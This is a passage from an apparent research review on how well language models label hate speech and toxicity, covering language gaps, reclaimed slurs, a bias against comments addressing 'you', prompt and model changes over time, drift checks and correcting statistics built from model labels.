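Smaller models can also learn from unlabelled text. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) further trained a small model on African social media posts before training it on the *AfriHate* labels, and its average F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.69. More than a third of the total gain came from Yoruba, where F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

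Training a small or open model for the language had the largest effects, both good and bad:

| Language | Measure | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | F1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0.83 | Llama-Krikri: 0.84 |
| Telugu | Accuracy | GPT-4o: 65% | MuRIL: 86% |
| Hindi | Accuracy | GPT-4o: 55% | XLM-R: 85% |
| Thai | F1 | o3: 0.80 | Gemma: 0.82 |
| Indonesian | F1 | o3: 0.89 | Gemma: 0.82 |
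| Mandarin | F1 | o3: 0.83 | Gemma: 0.65 |

The Telugu and Hindi models were trained on posts from the same collections as the test posts, so they could learn the raters' habits as well as the language, an advantage GPT-4o lacked. Ng and colleagues set a harder test by training Gemma on social media posts and testing it on separately written sentences. Training raised its F1 by 0.06 in Thai but lowered it by 0.12 in Mandarin. They suggest that the Mandarin training posts lacked the disguised spellings that appeared in the test.

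### Where newer models have narrowed the gap

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, is the best evidence of progress. Without any extra training, it had the highest F1 of the 12 models in all eight languages that Ng and colleagues tested, from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. It scored higher in Tamil (0.86) than in Singlish (0.83), the variety closest to English. Its scores did not drop sharply in any language, as those of the smaller models did in Tagalog and Tamil. However, the test kept only sentences on which all three native speakers agreed, so real posts would be harder.

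In *Pushback in a Haystack*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, reached moderate to high agreement with native speakers, though they agreed more with one another. The task was not moderation, and the speakers started from the same suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement. A model with better language skills can still have very low precision when violations are rare, as GPT-5.1 did in Tonneau and colleagues' test. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better in Greek or Bangla than the models in these studies, but a platform would need to test them in each language.

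Such a test needs enough posts per language, because the gap between the best and worst languages is partly due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 items per language, the best and worst results differed by 9 percentage points on average. Detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 items per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The test needs that many harmful posts and that many harmless posts in each language, because a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

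The gap between Claude's precision in Greek and in English is too large to be this kind of luck. Claude flagged roughly 280 Greek and 290 English tweets, which gives 95% intervals for precision of about 70% to 80% in Greek and 88% to 95% in English.

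## Where labels fail by kind of speech

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failures on one kind of speech, just as it can hide failures in one language. Suppose 40 of 1,000 test posts contain a reclaimed slur, and a model wrongly labels all 40 as hate speech but labels 95% of the other 960 correctly. Its accuracy is 91%, compared with 95% if it had labeled all 40 correctly. Few teams would investigate a four-point difference, even though everyone who wrote one of those 40 posts gets a wrong decision.

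Many known errors involve posts whose meaning is hard to judge from their wording, such as insults that don't target a protected group, quoted hate speech, hostility expressed in ordinary words, and slurs used among friends.

### Offensive but not hateful

Under most policies, an insult is hate speech only if it targets someone for a protected characteristic. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example of "you are awful at this" in an online game, which the game's moderators might call toxic but which isn't hate speech. In Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter test, the most common false alarms were offensive tweets without a protected target.

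The wording of the question matters a great deal here. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label comments from Reddit and the social network Gab that people had already labelled for hate speech. Haiku judged them once for toxicity and once for hate speech. The last column below follows from the other published figures:

| | Comments flagged | Non-hateful comments flagged | Hateful comments flagged |
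|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit, asked about toxicity | 47.6% | 33.1% | about 95% |
| Reddit, asked about hate speech | 14.8% | 5.8% | about 44% |
| Gab, asked about toxicity | 63.6% | 37.5% | about 98% |
| Gab, asked about hate speech | 41.0% | 12.6% | about 78% |

A toxicity label can be correct for a non-hateful insult, but it becomes a mistake when a platform uses it to enforce a hate speech rule. Asking about hate speech instead of toxicity removed most of these wrong flags, but Haiku then missed more than half of the hateful Reddit comments.

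### Quoting hate and expressing it

Software that reacts to a slur itself does not distinguish between using the word to insult someone and mentioning it, as when a person reports having been called it. One post in Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, strings several slurs together in a mocking voice and then condemns people who talk that way. Perspective API, the commercial toxicity scorer, gave the post a very high score for attacking an identity, 0.62 higher than the share of raters from the targeted community who would have wanted a fellow member's post reported.

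These errors affect people who object to hate speech or describe their own experience of it. But a platform cannot exempt all quotations, because a user can also quote a hateful slogan to spread it.

### Hostility without a slur

A post can attack a group without using any listed term. Liartis and colleagues give the example of a writer who wants a man jailed, claiming that he is a terrorist because he is a Muslim. When Claude judged only the terms that matched the researchers' vocabularies, it caught 29% or 30% of the hateful tweets in each of the three languages.

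Models can also miss many posts with harmful intent. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had four models judge whether a writer was promoting harm, regardless of how crude the words were. On 20,000 news comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time but found only 25% of the comments with harmful intent. GPT-5.2 was right 91% of the time and found 33%. Accuracy could stay high because no more than about 11% of the comments had harmful intent.

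The low recall is a rough figure, because the intent labels for the 20,000 comments came from GPT-4.1's scores rather than from people. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and a fixed rule turned the scores into a label. The rule labeled a text as harmful in intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and an approving attitude, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. Five people checked 200 texts from the study's four datasets, and their majority agreed with the rule's intent label on 84% of them. Because so few comments are harmful, a small share of wrong reference labels can account for many of the apparent misses.

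### What community members said about reclaimed slurs

Chance and colleagues collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, "bitch", and the f-word that targets gay people. The posts came mostly from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets. Twenty-one members of the targeted groups, six to nine per slur, labelled them. They judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, and whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the opposite.

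The raters disagreed widely. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

| Question | F-word | "Bitch" | N-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it a reclaimed use? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Report it if the writer is a group member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the writer is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Interviews with seven of the raters suggest some reasons. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. Others described differences between generations and countries. One said that women and queer people in the United States often use "bitch" flippantly, while another said that people in some other countries use it more openly to attack women. Sometimes the post gave too little information to judge, and one interviewee said that some lines "could be nothing or hate speech".

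The team recruited a small group of raters through organisations for people working in AI, so the raters' answers do not represent whole communities. But the result still undermines a common remedy, hiring raters from the targeted group and treating their majority vote as the right answer.

Perspective's scores matched the raters' views most closely when the raters imagined the writer as an outsider. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.14 if the writer was an outsider and 0.42 if the writer was Black. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 "fags" at once, in which the word was British slang for cigarettes.

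### What the models did with reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) ran eight newer systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four were moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The reference label was the raters' majority view of whether the use was reclaimed.

Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs and was highest for "bitch". For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and never above 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed", and only after the team added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This is a reason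 not to use it on social media, but it isn't a fair test of the model's intended job, which is checking requests to chatbots.

The low kappas for the n-word are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. The raters agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict on whether these posts were reclaimed, so their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent model could not match it reliably. The raters also assumed that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this. The flagging patterns are stronger evidence against the models. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at very high rates, even though its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which most reclaimed uses do not do.

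Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, found a similar problem with slang that is not necessarily a slur. Their public dataset consists of 3,405 sentences that contain queer slang and annotators judged harmless. Even so, hate speech detectors rated terms from African-American and Latine communities as more toxic than other queer slang.

The missing information is often who wrote the post. In the same project, volunteers labelled some of the sentences the lead annotator had already labelled. Their agreement with the lead annotator (Gwet's AC1) was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its writer belonged to the group in question. These figures suggest that people often cannot recognise a reclaimed use from tone and phrasing, though Liartis and colleagues argue that they often can.

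A platform could try to predict each writer's identity, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. Chance and Chang suggest sending such posts to human reviewers and involving the communities in writing the policy. A human reviewer could look at the conversation and the account, but a single reviewer's verdict would still depend heavily on which community member reviewed the post.

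### When "you" counts as toxic

The failures described so far affect a small share of posts, but Yue and Vance found one that affects ordinary conversation. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each labelled for toxicity by crowd workers, usually four per comment. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled them using the same question, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open models labelled a sample. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold. Haiku flagged 22%, and Sonnet 27%.

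Haiku's extra flags were more common in comments that used the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, judged against the other raters, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

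This changes conclusions about how conversations develop, because people address one another more as a discussion goes on. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain such a word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore flags more comments deeper in a thread, and toxicity appears to rise:

| | Crowd labels | Haiku's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in toxicity with each level of reply | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
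| Change each time a thread doubles in length | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
| Toxicity of replies to toxic comments, relative to other replies | 2.39 times | 1.80 times |

A researcher using Haiku's labels would report that discussions grow more toxic as they go on, whereas the crowd's labels show a slight decline in toxicity. Haiku's labels also reversed the order in 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites where the crowd's labels clearly showed which site had the larger share of toxic comments.

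To test whether the word "you" itself was responsible for the distortion, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments and had the models label the edited comments. This removed 67% of Haiku's distortion of the trend with reply depth and 73% of Sonnet's.

In some cases, the models seem to correctly flag rudeness that the crowd missed. No rater objected to a comment telling someone that they clearly ate lead paint chips as a child, and Haiku's flag on it is easy to defend. But missed rudeness does not explain the general pattern. Even among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise offensive, Haiku's flagging rate rose from 8% for those without "you" to 43% for those with four or more uses of it. Raters who saw the comment being answered also did not find that toxicity rose with depth.

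A model that flags three times as many comments as people do could distort a trend for that reason alone. Yue and Vance therefore had Haiku and Sonnet rate each comment in the sample from 0 to 100, and counted only the highest-rated 7.5% as toxic, to match the share the crowd flagged. The distortion shrank by about two thirds. In this sample, the toxic share fell by 0.16 points per level under the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.23 under Haiku's and 0.33 under Sonnet's. For Haiku, most of the improvement came from the rating scale and its new definition of toxicity, since the distortion was less than half the original even when its ratings flagged 20% of comments. For Sonnet, most of it came from flagging fewer comments.

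With flagging rates matched this way, all seven models flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s at least three times as often as those with none. The two Claude models agreed best with the crowd, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.33, but they distorted the trend most, so a team that chose its model by kappa would have picked one of the worst for measuring it.

### The stated definition or the model's own

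A model's training data includes thousands of discussions of toxicity and hate speech, so the model may apply a definition learned from them instead of the one in the prompt. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), the study behind the Caltech article with the gaming example, tested nine models on five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive speech. The models first labelled posts from the category name alone, then again with the dataset's definition, with four labelled examples, with both, or with a definition from a different dataset.

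The right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across the revised prompts, models corrected 34.8% of their initial errors. About a fifth of the first answers were wrong, so correcting a third of those errors should have raised accuracy by about seven points. The revised prompts must also have made models change many correct answers to wrong ones. Errors made with over 90% confidence changed least often, in only 20.8% of cases.

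Narrow definitions, which required a protected target, led the models to flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few posts, and the broadest definitions led them to flag 9 to 13 points too many. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so a platform could not use it to detect that it had pasted in the wrong policy.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. A team could use this check to shortlist models without labelled posts, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace a test on real labels.

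The human raters may also have departed from the written definitions. On comments from Fox News, accuracy was highest with a definition written for a Twitter dataset. If the people who labelled those comments did not follow their written definition, a model that followed it exactly would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same question by having models judge each text under separate criteria. A text is unsafe under the intention criterion if the writer promotes harm, and unsafe under the demonstration criterion if it contains usable instructions or details. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" should be labeled unsafe for intention but safe for demonstration, because it doesn't explain how to do it. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe under both criteria.

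The table covers only texts for which the two criteria require different answers. A model had to get both right, so random guessing would score 25%:

| | News comments | X posts | OpenAI's moderation dataset | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

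These low scores have two different causes. On the news comments, Gemini's score of 25% matches its recall for harmful intent, so it probably missed the hostility and answered "safe" both times. GPT-5.2's results on the chatbot conversations are better evidence of confusion between the criteria, because the model found 73% of the texts with harmful intent but got only 17% of the pairs right. Errors in the reference labels cannot explain scores this low, since the human majority agreed with those labels on 84% of texts for intention and 98% for demonstration.

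### What a clearer prompt can fix

A clearer prompt helps most when the model lacks a rule it can apply from the text alone. After reading early results, Liartis and colleagues told their models to distinguish a writer's own words from reported speech and to treat quotations as non-hateful. They say this and other prompt changes improved performance, but they give no before-and-after figures. The instruction plausibly worked, because the text of a post often shows that it is quoting someone.

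Even a rule like this does not always work. Zhang and colleagues' third criterion, appearance, instructed models to disregard mild, joking or quoted offensive words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. All four models still produced many more false positives than false negatives on news comments and chatbot conversations, and their accuracy on the news comments was only 57% to 63%.

Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs, which raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and Google's ShieldGemma but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it became more lenient in general. Its average score for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real abuse. For the general-purpose models, the new prompt also included an instruction to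 assume that the writer belonged to the group targeted by the slur. Some of their gain may come from that assumption, which a platform usually cannot verify.

None of the prompts that Yue and Vance tried reduced the bias against "you". Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length increased it by 0.83. Showing it the comment being answered also increased the distortion. Adding eight labelled examples raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27, the highest of the four prompts compared on agreement, but increased the distortion by 0.29. A team that revises its prompt should therefore compare error rates before and after the change for each kind of speech, including ordinary replies that say "you".

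## Changes across runs, models and years

A model may label the same post differently because its output varies between runs, someone rewords the prompt, the provider replaces the model, or a word in the post takes on a new meaning. To measure one of these effects, a researcher has to hold the other three fixed. Variation between runs is the baseline for the rest. If two runs of the same prompt differ on 3% of items and a new prompt changes the labels on 4%, the new wording probably had little effect.

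### A word list that changed with every run

The *HALTT* team set out to find English words, such as "snowflake", that kept an ordinary meaning while gaining or losing a hostile one. It merged nine lists of abusive terms and cut the result down in stages:

| Step | Terms left |
|---|---:|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular words of at least four letters that have a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
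| Keep words with both derogatory and neutral definitions that occur in old newspapers and in modern posts, but not too often | 2,503 |
| Have a small model judge the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Have two larger models judge the words by the standards of two eras | 23 |
| Read the definitions and sample uses by hand | 19 |

Models learn mostly from recent text and tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it always had been. The team therefore hid the word and gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only the definitions. They asked it whether at least one definition was offensive and at least one was not.

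Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then received the 522 words themselves. Each model answered one prompt as a linguist from the early 20th century and another as a modern computational linguist. In each role, it had to list the words that were hateful by the standards of that period. A word that only one persona listed became a candidate for a change in meaning.

The candidate words varied greatly from run to run. Two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20% on average, and some runs shared almost nothing with the others. Single runs of the two models overlapped by about 5%. The design adds to this variation because each candidate depends on two answers, and a change in either one adds or removes the word.

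The two prompts also used different definitions. The historical prompt asked for words that attack a protected group, while the modern one also accepted words that demean people by "social categories". This difference alone can make a word seem to have changed. For example, "scab" is on the final list, although workers were already using it against strikebreakers in the 19th century.

### Why 20% is less alarming than it looks

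Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with itself 91% to 97% of the time, which makes 20% look dreadful. But they counted agreement on every item, whereas overlap ignores the items that both runs left out. The usual formula is

overlap = words on both lists / words on either list

Suppose two runs each list 15 of the 522 words and have five in common. The overlap is 5 of the 25 words that at least one run listed, or 20%. The runs also agree on the 497 words that neither listed, so they agree on 502 of 522 words, or 96%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.31. Two lists of 15 words picked at random would overlap by only about 1.5%.

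Overlap is still the right measure for anyone who plans to use the list. If two equally long lists overlap by 20%, a word on one has a one-in-three chance of being on the other. At 5% overlap, the chance is about one in ten.

### Pooling the runs

The team's remedy was to run each model ten times, collect every candidate that a model found in any run, and keep those that both models had found. This rescues words that turn up only now and then but drops most flukes. If both models are equally likely to list a word and every run is independent, the chances are:

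| Chance of listing the word in one run | One model finds it at least once in ten runs | Both models do |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% |
| 5% | 40% | 16% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro accumulated 48 candidates and Gemini 3 Flash accumulated 36. The pooled lists shared 23 of 61 distinct candidates (38%). The team read those 23 and rejected four: "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

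The paper also tracked five words already known to qualify, and all five made the final list. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the historical prompt listed "snowflake", one of the five, as a word that was not offensive at the time. The prompt also listed "retarded", another word on the final list, as not offensive then.

Pooling also makes the result depend on the number of runs, because using more than ten per model would make both lists longer. The two models belong to one family and probably share some mistakes, which comparing their lists does not remove. Publishing how many of the 20 runs found each word would let users choose a stricter rule, such as three runs out of ten for each model.

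### Changes to the prompt

In *HALTT*, changing the prompt also had a large effect at the hidden-word stage. Qwen kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words when the prompt included two solved examples and, where available, a quotation for each definition, but only 522 when it included neither. *HALTT* attributes the difference to the quotations, but the shorter prompt also lacked the examples, so either could explain it.

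A prompt change that alters few verdicts can still greatly reduce the number of posts a model flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of Bluesky's policy, ranging from short label descriptions to the full text with its reasons and detailed rules. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. Yet two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, gave 95% and 96% of posts the same verdict under all four versions. This is possible because models flag few posts. If a model flags 8% of posts under one prompt and only half of those under another, 96% of its decisions stay the same, but the platform removes half as many posts.

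The choice of examples in the prompt also affected the results. Majumdar and colleagues tried ten typical posts for each label, then the ten posts most similar to the one under review. Across ten models, the similar posts raised the average false-positive rate from 13.6% to 28.7%, mainly because the models labelled more harmless posts as rude. Thomas and colleagues had found that similar examples usually helped. One likely reason is that the Bluesky prompts contained more violations than harmless posts, and the harmless ones came from verified organisations, which seldom write like ordinary users.

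Giving a model a personality in the prompt can change its labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned 16 personality types to four language models. Both the personality and the model affected how often the labels differed from human ones. On one dataset, Ministral 8B's labels often differed from the human labels in 70% or more of cases.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared systems on the same 958,500 hateful sentences, which they built from a template. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference between groups in one system's average scores could come only from the group's name.

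The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, for hateful sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

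The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied less for race, gender and sexual orientation than for education, class and interest groups.

The same score can lead to different decisions. OpenAI's service flags sentences that score above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scores 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each general-purpose model began calling a sentence hateful, and found that it varied by group. For some slurs, the cut-off for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was near zero. That estimate is uncertain because a model that flags nearly every sentence about a group leaves too few unflagged sentences to locate the cut-off.

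The systems' scores differed most clearly on praise that contained a slur. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Either result is defensible, because one policy might ban the word in any sentence and another might ban only attacks. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, which explains part of the difference. A platform that gave the models its own definition would probably see smaller differences.

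### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models, but two newer studies cover parts of it. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It matched the human label on 86% of them. F1 for hate speech was lowest for texts about Asian people (0.75) and Black people (0.76), and highest for texts about Christians (0.96). The texts in this study differed from group to group, so harder texts or less reliable human labels may explain some of the gap.

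Majumdar and colleagues gave several models the same full policy and real posts, including images. They scored the models on 1,000 random posts, of which people had judged 27 unsafe, and on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled:

| Model | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, already labelled posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
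| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

The choice of model therefore still mattered in 2026, even with a detailed policy. But there were so few violations that the gap in recall between the best and worst models was only two or three posts. The models differed more in precision. More than two thirds of GPT-5.6 Terra's flags were wrong, compared with fewer than half of Gemini's.

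Some disagreements between models had no clear answer. Two researchers reviewed the already labelled posts on which Gemma and Qwen differed and judged which model had decided better. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it harmless, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Switching models would change the labels of such posts without making the labels clearly better or worse.

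### When a model is no longer available

Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that filtered the English and French vocabularies, and programs that call it on Anthropic's own platforms now get an error. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) scheduled the model's removal from Snowflake's platform for April 28, about two months after the retirement.

Studies can quickly become impossible to repeat when the model or service they used is withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, three months after Fasching and Lelkes published their comparison. Perspective API, which many hate speech detection studies of the past decade used, will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

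Google sometimes redirects requests to a different model instead of returning an error, which would at least alert the researcher. It shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, and the old name now leads to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since October 8, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model in the Bluesky study published in September, have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who reran that study's code today would get results from a different model, possibly without noticing. Outsiders may not be able to detect an update. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the study they were repeating.

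Model providers also remove settings. A model's "temperature" controls how random its choice of words is, and researchers often set it to zero so that repeated runs give nearly the same answer. Anthropic removed this setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and Google deprecated its own in July. Researchers who use these models increasingly have to measure the variation between runs because they cannot suppress it.

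Repeating the vocabulary study with a newer Claude model would test whether the method works with that model, but a different result would not show that the original one was wrong. People can still check what Claude produced in the published vocabularies, and they could check much more of the work if a team also saved its prompts, the rejected terms and Claude's reasoning. Open models are safer for later checks because researchers can keep a copy. Becker and colleagues could still obtain the same versions of four open models that the original *HateBench* study used.

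Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and recommends testing the replacement well before the retirement date. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models available again. Unless it does, the notice period may be the last chance to run the old and new models on the same items.

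### Words that gain or lose a hostile meaning

*HALTT* describes three ways in which its words became hostile. Some were names of things or animals that people applied to a person, such as "snowflake" and "swine". Some were personal names or occupations that became stereotypes, such as "Karen" and "wench". Others were technical descriptions that became insults, such as "retarded".

The ordinary meaning usually survives, and together the 19 words have 73 neutral definitions and 44 derogatory ones. A list that includes "snowflake" will match posts about the weather, but one that omits it will miss the insult. As the hostile use spreads or fades, an unedited list will produce more correct matches or more false alarms.

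Words can also lose their hostility when people stop using them or the targeted group reclaims them. All 19 words in *HALTT* moved towards hostility, but the paper cautions that its sources made this likely. The older texts were newspapers, whose editors kept most slurs out, and many of the newer ones came from extremist forums.

A fixed model also becomes outdated. Its training doesn't cover slang that appeared later, so the prompt has to explain it. *HALTT* cites work by Florio and colleagues in which the F1 of hate speech classifiers fell by more than 10% to 15% on posts from a period far from that of their training data. A newer model can have the opposite problem with old posts, because it may interpret words in them by hostile meanings they have today. The prompt should specify whether to use current meanings, which a platform wants, or those of the time, which a historian wants.

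### A routine for detecting drift

No single test can distinguish all these changes. A team that relies on a model's labels needs several:

| Check | When to do it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model and prompt twice on the same items | At the start and after every change | Variation between runs |
| Rerun a fixed set of human-labelled items | At every change of model or prompt, and monthly | Effects of a new model or prompt, including unannounced ones |
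| Have people label a fresh random sample | Every quarter | New language, topics or kinds of users |
| Mix some old items into the fresh sample and have people relabel them blind | Every quarter | Changes in how people judge |

The fixed set is sensitive because both models label the same items. Suppose that a new model is wrong on 35 of 1,000 items that the old one labelled correctly, and right on 15 that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points, say from 90% to 88%. The test statistic is

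z = (35 − 15) / √(35 + 15) = 2.8

which is well above 1.96, the usual cut-off for a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the team had tested each model on a different sample of 1,000 items, the same fall would give a z of only about 1.4.

The set should include ordinary posts and near misses as well as known violations. In the Bluesky study, all four models in the table scored 0.92 on posts that the platform had already labelled, so testing only on such posts would have shown no difference between them. The team should also keep part of the set hidden from the prompt writers, who will otherwise gradually tailor the prompt to those items.

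A fixed set of old posts cannot reveal new slang. Suppose recall stays at 85% on the fixed set but falls to 70% on a fresh sample. If the fresh sample contained 100 violations, the 95% interval for recall would be about 60% to 78%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model and prompt have probably not changed, so the team should read the missed posts for new terms or topics. If recall falls on both sets, a change in the model or prompt is the more likely cause. To collect enough violations, the team can sample flagged and unflagged posts separately and weight the results.

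People's judgments change too. If raters now accept a word they marked as hateful two years ago, the reference labels in the fixed set are out of date, and a model that still matches them is wrong by current standards. The team should keep both the old and new labels, with their dates, so it can still compare models over time.

The fresh sample can also help show whether a word list is out of date. If a growing share of hateful posts match no term, this suggests that the list lacks new slang. If a growing share of the posts that match a term are harmless, its hostile sense may be fading or another sense may have become more common.

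The team should break down every result by language and category. If a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% in English but lowers it from 85% to 70% in Greek, and Greek makes up 5% of the posts, overall accuracy still rises by about one point. This breakdown requires extra items from small languages and rare categories.

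## Correcting counts and statistics made from model labels

Regular checks measure how often a model is wrong, but they do not correct the figures a team publishes from its labels. Many of these figures are totals or comparisons, such as the prevalence of hate speech or the gap between two sites, and they can be badly wrong even when the labels are good enough for sorting posts.

### Errors that do not cancel

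In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the model missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 45 harmless posts. Such errors cancel in the total only when misses and false alarms are equal in number. Here the model flags 125 posts where people flag 100, so its prevalence figure is a quarter too high despite raw agreement of 93.5%. Using the model to label a million posts would narrow the margin of error, but the figure would still be too high.

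Model labels give misleading comparisons between groups when the model's error rates differ between them. Suppose that 10% of posts are violations in each of two communities, and the model catches 80% of them in both. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the first community and 8% in the second, perhaps because people there say "you" more often. The model will then flag 12.5% of posts in the first community and 15.2% in the second. With 10,000 posts from each, a standard test would find very strong evidence that the violation rates differ, even though they are the same.

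Equal error rates make real differences in prevalence look smaller. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a gap appears at 75% of its true size (0.80 − 0.05), so a small gap is easy to miss.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate and found that the study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, compared human and GPT-4o labels of real news headlines. In the human labels, headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were less likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. GPT-4o's labels showed the opposite, even though its agreement with people on this task (a kappa of 0.57) was the highest of the three tasks in the study.

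### How often the conclusions are wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how common such reversals and other wrong conclusions are. The word "hacking" in the title echoes "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

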